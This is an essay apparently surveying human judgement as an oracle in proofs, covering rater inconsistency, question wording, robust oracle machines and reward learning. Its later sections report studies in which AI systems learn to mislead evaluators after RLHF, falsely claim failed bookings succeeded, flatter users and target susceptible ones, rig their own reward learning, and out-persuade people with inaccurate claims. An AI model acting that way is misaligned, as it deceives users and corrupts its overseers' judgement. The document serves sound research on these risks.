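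Yes-or-no questions can produce a similar conflict. Suppose a company is liable only if a contract is valid and the company broke it. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks the contract is valid but unbroken, and Chloe thinks it is broken but invalid. By majority vote, the contract is valid and the company broke it, but the company isn't liable. A reduction that queries the two conditions separately therefore gets the opposite answer from one that queries liability directly.

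### Disagreement between people and changes of mind

If 75% of people in a survey say "yes", it may be that three quarters of people always say "yes" and the rest always say "no", or that everyone is undecided and says "yes" three times in four. Asking each person once can't distinguish these cases. If researchers ask the same people twice, nobody changes their answer in the first case, while 37.5% do in the second if the two answers are independent. This matters for amplification, because in the first case additional answers add information only if they come from new people.

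In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment on disagreement between people that they ran in 2021 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, both committees accepted 99, both rejected 462 and they disagreed on 203. Authors withdrew the other 118.

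The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0% counts withdrawn papers as agreements, and without them the figure is 26.6%. If every paper had a right decision, one committee must have been wrong each time they disagreed, so at least 203 of the 1,528 decisions, or 13%, were wrong. There could be many more errors, because both committees could be wrong about the same paper.

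On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. Authors put more effort into answering whichever committee had given them better scores, which may have skewed the results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an earlier version of the experiment, from 2014, which gave a similar result, with the committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers.

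None of this means that any reviewer would have changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the committees' leaders the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the leaders called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they said that the other committee had been right. But these leaders knew what they had decided, and people may be reluctant to abandon a decision they have to defend.

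A person can also read the question differently from everyone else and still be consistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people judged 30 AI outputs on criteria that included whether each output kept to the scope of the task. One person marked a single output as below target on scope and another marked 13, so they disagreed on at least 12 of the 30. The study attributes the disagreement mainly to how people interpreted the scoring instructions. It measured how consistently each person answered separately, using five repeated questions.

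### How often people repeat their own answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people judge AI answers the same way twice. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better", compared with 59% for "slightly better".

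If everyone has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability p, two reports agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then implies that p is 80%, only a little better than the 75% of the running example. But the sample is small, and two sessions can't show whether people misreported a stable preference or changed their minds. Because weak preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This restriction is a practical version of the promise, and it left 291 of 821 judgements.

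People judged similarity more consistently than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they rated how alike two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. This is good consistency for a rating, but if a reduction converts ratings of 4 or 5 into "yes" and the rest into "no", a change from 3 to 4 reverses the answer.

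The largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three of the five planned sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

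On average, people departed from their most common answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs. Two randomly picked answers from the same person to the same case conflict more often than that. For example, someone who sees a case ten times and chooses the same patient eight times departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 pairs of their answers (36%) conflict.

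Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes beyond random error. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random error alone would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so this suggests that some people had changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

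Most training data can't separate these possibilities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's preferences. This method treats each label as a noisy sample of one stable preference, which enough labels will reveal. The rater's state may instead change between labels. The available datasets typically record the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the rater's earlier questions, so nobody can reconstruct the transcript t on which a history-dependent answer depends.

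### What the remedies cost

Fixing the order of the questions makes the reduction's output well defined again. It can also reduce what the proof has to assume. The chance that all 100 answers are right is the product of the chances that each is right when all the earlier ones were, so the proof has to assume a minimum accuracy only along the transcript with no mistakes. But this helps only if people rarely err. At 75% accuracy, hardly anyone gets through the list without a mistake, so the minimum also has to hold after wrong answers.

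The theorem then covers only one of 100! possible orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and there may be no reason to prefer that one. It also can't serve as a step in a larger reduction that asks other questions first. A list fixed in advance rules out methods such as binary search, which choose each question based on the previous answer. Fixing a rule for choosing the next question allows these methods, but the proof then has to cover every transcript the rule can produce.

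Using new judges for each question removes the history instead, and lets reductions be chained again. The 7,500 answers in the running example then require 7,500 people instead of 75, and the chain of 10,000 questions requires 1.11 million people at 111 per question. Each judge must also read whatever context the question requires, and any earlier answers in that context can influence the new judge too.

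The resulting theorem is about a population, so this remedy doesn't work when the answer has to come from a particular person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, only the participant could say which answer they preferred. HumanBest has a similar difficulty if only one grandmaster can solve the problem. New judges also don't prevent majority cycles or contradictions caused by wording.

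A dated standard defines the right answer as the one people would give on a certain date, to a certain wording and under set conditions. The standard is then a fixed function that a proof can use, but the theorem guarantees only that the output matches people's views on that date. If each of 100 answers independently has a 6% chance of changing by the time someone uses the result, the chance that all 100 still hold is about 0.2%. Collecting every answer on the chosen date also means the answers are cached, so nobody can later reduce random error by asking again.

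When a person's preference changes over time, someone also has to choose which version an AI system should follow. Keswani and colleagues ask whether it should be the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these. They argue that the system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention. A record of people's choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred, so applying this rule would require evidence of why the preference changed.

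## What remains of a proof when the question changes the answer

An algorithm that writes its own questions can choose their order or wording to get a particular answer, which nobody did in most of the examples so far. If most people answer "yes" to both "Is this clause fair?" and "Is this clause unfair?", the algorithm can get either verdict by choosing which question to ask. This is influence, a change in a person's answer that comes from the wording, the timing or the asker, while the facts asked about stay the same.

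A proof that accounts for influence has to split each question into a content c and a wording w. The content is what the question is about, such as whether a clause is fair. The wording is everything else about how the question reaches people, including who asks it and when. Let O(c, w) be the answer people give, and W(c) the set of wordings the algorithm may use. To set random error aside, suppose O(c, w) is the majority answer of a very large group. W(c) includes negated forms such as "Is this clause unfair?", with the answers reversed.

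The usual models don't separate a question's content from its wording. In *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), which extends Wang's framework, a "stationary" oracle draws each answer from a distribution that depends only on the query's string of symbols, so two wordings of the same content are separate queries. Whoever writes a proof has to specify which strings express the same question, which can be hard. For example, "Is this clause fair, given that both sides signed it freely?" might reword the original question or add a new fact.

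### Three readings of "people say yes"

Once the algorithm chooses the wording, the statement that people say "yes" to a content c can mean three different things:

- *Some wording*: at least one wording in W(c) gets a "yes".
- *Random wording*: at least two thirds of the wordings in W(c) get a "yes", so a wording drawn at random probably does.
- *Every wording*: all the wordings in W(c) get a "yes".

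The some-wording reading resembles the definition of NP, in which one piece of evidence is enough to establish a "yes". In NP, a machine checks the evidence, so false claims have none that passes, but nothing checks a wording. In the clause example, people answer "yes" to both "Is this clause fair?" and "Is this clause unfair?", so a reduction that accepts the first "yes" it finds will output whichever claim it tests first.

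Under the random-wording reading, a claim and its denial can't both pass, because a claim that passes leaves at most one third of the wordings to support its denial. If half the wordings of the question about the clause use "fair" and half use "unfair", the two halves get opposite answers, so the question has no defined answer. But this reading tolerates misleading wordings as long as they are in the minority. If 99 wordings in 100 get the right answer, the question passes easily and nothing in the proof reveals the hundredth, even though an algorithm that doesn't draw its wordings at random may use that one every time.

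Only the every-wording reading protects against an algorithm that picks its wordings freely. The choice of wording can't change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong if people share a misconception that no wording removes. But few questions may have a defined answer, because people must answer every wording the same way. Suppose each wording independently has a 1% chance of misleading people. The chance that people answer every wording correctly is then about 37% for a question with 100 wordings and about 4 in 100,000 for a question with 1,000.

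Confirming that a question passes is also hard. If one wording in 100 is misleading, a test of 300 random wordings will find a misleading one about 95% of the time. If one in a million is misleading, the same confidence requires testing about 3 million wordings. A proof can make this easier by allowing fewer wordings, such as a single fixed template, but then it doesn't cover an algorithm that departs from the template.

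### Searching for misleading wordings

Suppose that 20% of questions have one misleading wording in 100, and the rest have none. An asker who picks wordings at random gets the wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, of questions. An asker who seeks out and finds the misleading wordings gets the wrong answer on 20%, which is 100 times as many, even though the questions and the people answering are the same.

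The asker may also search only some of the possible wordings. The table shows what happens in the running example of 100 questions if the asker tries several wordings of each question and keeps a misleading one whenever it turns up. Each question is assumed to have an independent 20% chance of being vulnerable.

| Wordings tried per question | Questions answered wrongly | Chance that all 100 answers are right |
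|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 10 | 2% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 20% | about 2 in 10 billion |

A program doesn't need to understand psychology to search for a wording that makes people say "yes". It can reword the question until they do, then discard its earlier attempts. If it can predict people's answers with a model, it can run the whole search without asking anyone.

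Irving assumes that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions. Here ε is 0.2% for the random asker and 20% for the searching asker. Someone who measured ε on randomly worded questions and used it in a proof about a system that writes its own questions would underestimate the error rate by a factor of 100.

New judges don't help if they all see the same wording. Suppose a misleading wording lowers each person's accuracy from 75% to 25%. The majority of 75 new judges is then right only about twice in a million, so amplification turns a likely error into a nearly certain one. If each judge instead gets a wording drawn at random, the asker doesn't control the draw, and one wording in 100 is misleading, then average accuracy is 74.5% and the majority is almost always right.

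### If every answer can be steered

Now take the extreme case. For every content c and either answer b, the algorithm can quickly find a wording to which people will answer b, whatever the facts are. If it always uses such wordings, people tell it nothing, and this is easy to prove:

1. Let M be an algorithm that asks people 100 questions in this way. Before it asks each question, it has already settled on the answer b that it will get.
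2. Build a second machine that works as M does but writes down b instead of asking.
3. Both machines have the same answers at every step, so they produce the same output. The second uses no people and takes hardly any longer than M.

Everything M can compute, an ordinary machine can therefore compute alone.

The algorithm could still learn something by choosing a neutral wording, if it knew which wording was neutral and had no stake in the answer. It is more worrying when the reader of the answers depends on a question writer who has a stake. For a fact that is equally likely to be true or false, Wang's ceiling of (1 + d)/2 also applies to whole transcripts of questions and answers. If the writer can produce the same transcript whether the fact is true or false, the distance d is zero and the ceiling is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

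The ceiling falls less when the writer can steer only some answers. Suppose people say "yes" to every true claim, and the writer can also get a "yes" to a share s of false ones. Then d is 1 − s and the ceiling is 1 − s/2, which is 90% if the writer can steer a fifth of the false claims and 70% if the writer can steer three fifths. False claims may also take more attempts than true ones to get a "yes", even if they all get one eventually. A reader can learn from the number of failed attempts, but only if the transcript includes them.

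If wording can completely steer people's answers, a membership proof is empty. People then say "yes" to every claim under the some-wording reading and to no claim under the every-wording reading. Their verdict is the same for all claims, so a machine can give it without them. It doesn't help to say instead that people can solve a problem if, in each case, some wording gets the right answer out of them. That definition admits every yes-or-no problem, just as taking the answer of whoever is right did for HumanBest, and only someone who already knows the right answer can pick the wording.

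A hardness proof fails if its reduction relies on people's answers. Suppose a reduction is meant to solve some problem A by asking people 100 questions. If the answers are steered, a machine that fills them in itself gives the same output as the reduction. So either a machine could have solved A efficiently without people, or the reduction is wrong on some cases of A. If machines can't solve A efficiently, the reduction must be wrong on some cases. The target problem may still be hard, but its hardness needs another proof. The reduction from 3SAT to CLIQUE is safe because it never asks a person anything.

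### Machines that stay correct whatever people answer

Some computations can consult an oracle without depending on it for correctness. Uwe Schöning introduced a theory of them in 1985, with human helpers in mind. *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005) describes the setting as a machine that asks a human operator for help. The machine should give the right output even when the operator is wrong or is replaced by someone with different knowledge, and good answers should make it faster.

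Schöning called a machine M robust if it always halts and accepts exactly the same inputs with every oracle A:

L(Mᴬ) = L(M^∅),

where L is the set of accepted inputs and ∅ is the oracle that answers "no" to everything. An oracle helps M if M runs in polynomial time when it consults that oracle. Bad answers can cost time, but they can't change the output.

CLIQUE shows how such a machine works. Suppose a network has 100 points, and the machine must decide whether 20 of them are all joined to each other. It goes through the points in order, asking the oracle each time whether some group of 20 joined points contains that point and all those already chosen. If the answer is "yes", it chooses the point. If the network contains such a group and all 100 answers are right, the chosen points form one. The machine then checks the 190 pairs itself and accepts if they are all joined. If the check fails,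 it ignores the answers and checks every group of 20. Arvind, Kobler and Schuler use the same construction in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, where the oracle guides a search for evidence, the machine checks what it finds, and it searches exhaustively if it finds nothing.

A misleading answer can make this machine very slow. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ groups of 20 points, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 17,000 years. Someone who steers the operator therefore can't make the machine give a false result but may prevent it from ever giving any result. Random error is less serious, because asking 75 people each question restores the fast search more than 99% of the time.

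If the network has no such group, even a perfect operator can't spare the machine the exhaustive search, because a true "no" comes with nothing to check. Schöning's requirement of speed on all inputs is therefore strict. He proved that some oracle can help a robust machine meet it exactly when the problem has short, checkable evidence for both "yes" and "no" answers, which means it belongs to NP ∩ coNP. Factoring is an example. The number 8,051 equals 83 × 97, and both factors are prime, which shows that it has a factor below 90 and none below 80 except 1.

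In *Revisiting a result of Ko*, Cintioli and Silvestri (1997) explain that few hard problems seem to belong to this class, which led Ker-I Ko to relax the requirement in 1987. Ko required the machine to be fast only when the right answer is "yes". With this one-sided help, robust machines can solve exactly the problems in NP, including CLIQUE.

They can't go further because an untrusted person can speed up a machine without endangering its correctness only if the problem has short evidence. Suppose a robust machine finishes quickly with the help of some oracle. The list of answers it received is then short. Anyone can run the machine again with that list in place of the oracle, and because the machine is robust, its output must be right wherever the answers came from. The list is therefore checkable evidence for the output.

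A machine that meets Schöning's definition is correct with every fixed oracle. It is also correct with people whose answers change with history and wording, provided it stores each answer and reuses it if the same question comes up again. Some fixed oracle would then have given all the answers in any one run, so the guarantee still applies. Stored answers were an obstacle to averaging out random error, but they do no harm here.

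The guarantee excludes most of the questions people would want a human oracle for. A robust machine gives the same output even when the oracle always answers "no", so with enough time it could do the task alone. People can save it time, but they can't supply a judgement it couldn't reach alone. If a clause is fair only because people judge it to be, no calculation can replace their answer, so no robust machine can decide whether the clause is fair.

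Arvind and colleagues also describe a randomized version, which they connect with interactive proofs, where a checker questions powerful but untrusted provers. The machine accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/4 when it has the right oracle, and accepts a false one with probability below 1/4 whatever the oracle answers. Such machines can verify far more than NP, including claims whose complete evidence would be exponentially long. One prover can answer all the questions, while the checker uses a second to make sure that the first one's answers don't depend on earlier questions.

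The same precaution is less effective with people. Two people who are each right 75% of the time often disagree even when neither has been asked anything before, so one disagreement is weak evidence that earlier questions changed an answer. If both get the same misleading wording, they are likely to make the same mistake, so comparing their answers can reveal an effect of earlier questions but not of the wording.

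### Riggable and influenceable learning

In the cases discussed so far, influence changed people's answers to particular questions. Influence is a different problem when a system asks people what its goal should be, because their answer determines what counts as success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, while already acting to get a high score.

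Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever the parent says. The banker's reward is easier to obtain, so the child scores 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. The question is the same whichever parent the child asks, so choosing a parent corresponds to choosing the wording. Whether this is a problem depends on what the child already knows about the parents.

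| What the child knows | After asking the mother | After asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | Banker half the time | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Always banker | Always doctor | Riggable |

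Armstrong and colleagues call learning uninfluenceable if the right reward function R depends only on the world μ that the agent is in, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about that world. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. If the parents agree, the world has settled the career, and asking either parent reveals it. If they disagree in even one possible world, no such rule exists, because in that world the mother's answer would make "banker" right and the father's would make "doctor" right.

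Learning is unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it will learn *on average*. If each parent has a 50% chance of answering "banker", the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the child already knows what each parent will say, choosing a parent means choosing a career, and the child learns nothing by asking.

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother leads the agent to become a banker, asking the father leads it to become a doctor, and asking the mother loses one point under either reward function. Asking the father is then better for a banker, by 10 points to 9, and for a doctor, by 1 point to 0. But the agent compares 9 points for asking the mother and becoming a banker with 1 point for asking the father and becoming a doctor, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues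 prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the strategy the agent rates best certain to do worse than another strategy under every reward function it might learn.

Refusing to ask can also be a form of influence. In a small simulated world, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and an agent that asks neither stays undecided between doctor and banker. The agent avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money, because it valued half of the banker's reward more than all of the doctor's. By its own count, it scored 4.9 points. By the doctor's standard, which it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

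Unriggable learning is safer, since the best strategy never involves a sure loss of this kind, but it can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads it plays White and its goal is for White to win, and on tails it plays Black and its goal is for Black to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing its side. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

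Armstrong and colleagues propose to repair a learning process by tying it to what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to follow whatever goal someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write the goal itself. If it must instead follow the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing one. But designers have to define such a goal carefully in advance. If the agent learns its goal by asking a parent, for example, they must define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A system that people can correct may therefore have a reason to influence their corrections.

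### When the person changes

In the child example, the parents stay the same and only the choice between them matters. Influence can also change what a person wants, and the change may last after the questions stop. Bringing in a new judge doesn't help if the aim was to serve the person who has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that if people form their preferences partly through contact with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. High approval then doesn't show whether the system has respected people's choices or shaped them.

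*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of decisions over time to cover people whose preferences the system can change. In the standard model, each of the system's actions may change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. Under the paper's definition, a system influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

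In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob originally scores each such action at −100, but once the system has influenced him, he scores it at +100. Doing nothing scores zero. If the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times, scoring each action by Bob's view at the time gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Scoring all ten by the original Bob's view gives −1,000, and scoring them by the influenced Bob's view gives +1,000. No strategy is best for both, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the influenced Bob wants it always to.

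Adding θ to the description of the world doesn't settle which of these totals to use. Wang's history-dependent oracles have the same limitation. They can represent that a person would answer differently after a different conversation, but they don't determine which answer is right.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. The table's middle column shows each one applied to the original Bob over more than two steps.

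| Whose preferences count | Effect on Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current person's, at each moment | Influenced | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The final person's | Influenced | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The original person's | Left alone | People stay locked into views they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | The system can't help people to develop better preferences |
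| The current person's, but the system may not alter how they develop | Left alone | In many cases the system may do nothing at all |
| The current person's, looking only one step ahead | Left alone | Quick tricks still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One version, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every possible version's, each compared with inaction | Left alone | Often only inaction is acceptable |

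Counting the original person's preferences is close to the dated standard, which fixes the right answer as the one people would give on a certain date. Changing people later can't change this standard, but satisfying an old preference can require changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and then keeps encouraging him although he now dislikes the life. The system does well at every step by his original standard but badly at every step by his new one.

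A shorter planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy either. In Bob's case, influence is worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead doesn't influence him. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses people's trust later, so planning further ahead makes it less attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, a system that counts current preferences will always influence people if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run rewards are higher afterwards.

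Most readers will treat the original Bob as the correct one, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Bob might, for instance, be a music student who hates practising at first and comes to love it. The two stories are identical in the model, so the choice of which Bob is correct has to come from outside it.

Two of the eight choices resemble familiar training methods. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to counting a person's current preferences at each moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is close to counting their final preferences, because they rate each answer after it has influenced them. Counting final preferences is the most dangerous choice for a proof in which human judgement defines correctness, because an algorithm could make its output correct by persuading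 people to agree with it, and the theorem would still hold.

Requiring that every possible version of a person prefer the system to its absence is like the every-wording reading, but applied to preferences instead of answers. The requirement is safe because no influence can produce a version that counts as harmed. It is restrictive for the same reason, and in Bob's case only inaction meets it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can take no action that every version would welcome, people should ask whether to build it at all.

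## How AI systems come to influence the people who judge them

An AI system can sway its judges even if nobody tells it to look for misleading wordings. Its training may have rewarded answers that people approve of, whether or not those answers are correct. It may argue for a position in conversation. Or it may just state an answer, which people accept because they expect it to be more reliable than their own.

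Some experiments on these effects use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often people reach a wrong verdict. Those results bear directly on whether a human oracle is correct. Other experiments measure how far people's opinions move, for example on immigration. Because there are no known answers to check opinions against, these experiments can show that people's answers depend on who talked to them first, but not that anyone became less accurate. That dependence is enough to invalidate a proof that assumes neutral wording.

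### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict how people will rate an AI system's answers, then adjust the system until its answers score highly. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the system can earn a higher score by giving answers that provoke mistakes most raters share, so training can favor those answers.

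Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five freelancers could consult the story and had three minutes per answer to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

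People working without a time limit produced the answer keys for both tasks. The key for the stories was the verdict of three to five people, and the key for the programs was a set of tests, 34 on average.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
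| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so the rise wasn't due to less effort. Those programs were harder to read, and even the faulty ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The arguments about stories were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more convincing.

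In the first row of the table, the share of correct verdicts falls from 57.1% to 41.5%, below one half. If every question had the same error rate, the majority of 75 evaluators would have been right about 89% of the time before training and about 7% after it.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short in training that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to sound correct, because it can't learn to answer correctly and isn't penalised for wrong answers.

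Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. They did find that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention this.

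The experiment is therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor its reward can find the right answer. That case matters for human oracles because people often want help with questions whose answers they can't check. But the experiment's 65% figure is not a suitable value in a proof for the rate at which people approve wrong answers after ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the underlying incentive, and note that production systems trained on users' feedback have already learned to mislead people.

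Later work has found the same combination of satisfied raters and worse language. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). These results don't include an error rate for the people judging the model.

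The ratings may also be a poor record of what people think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two sets of ratings used for RLHF and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in one direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness has no independent answer key, so this doesn't show which verdict was right. But if a reduction made 100 queries like these, about 19 of the majority answers would depend on whether the least consistent raters were included.

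### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its own users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or flattering them to please them.

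In a third setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings when the model encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions in its prompt and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not present the susceptible users as gullible.

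Standard tests often missed the change. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity hardly moved, and they didn't move at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

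These experiments used simulated users, which limits what they show about people, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The result about the 2% still shows how a measurement of an oracle's accuracy could miss a serious problem. Testing random users would give an error rate of at most 2%, because only 2% of them are affected, although the system might mislead those users nearly every time.

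A majority vote would protect against this kind of influence. A random panel of 75 people includes 1.5 susceptible ones on average, and a message aimed at them leaves the other votes unchanged. When the user is the only judge, nobody can outvote a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about them and so can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. A majority vote does not protect against these common weaknesses.

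### What makes a model persuasive

In conversation, a model can also change people's answers directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and tested what increased the difference.

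| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

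In the second row, a reward model predicted which reply would persuade the person most, which is a working version of the search for misleading wordings. The reward model helped the leading commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points on average.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that increased persuasion tended to make those claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive configurations, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all configurations. A person therefore read about 6.6 inaccurate claims in a highly persuasive conversation, compared with 0.9 in an average one.

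The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. This doesn't protect a judge, though, because a system whose only goal is to convince will still give its judge more false statements.

### AI against expert persuaders

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

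A proof that uses yes-or-no questions depends on how many people change sides, and many did. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

Most of the models' advantage came from the amount they wrote. They replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Designers of protocols with human judges could therefore limit how much and how fast the system writes, although in this experiment the restricted model was still as persuasive as a very good debater.

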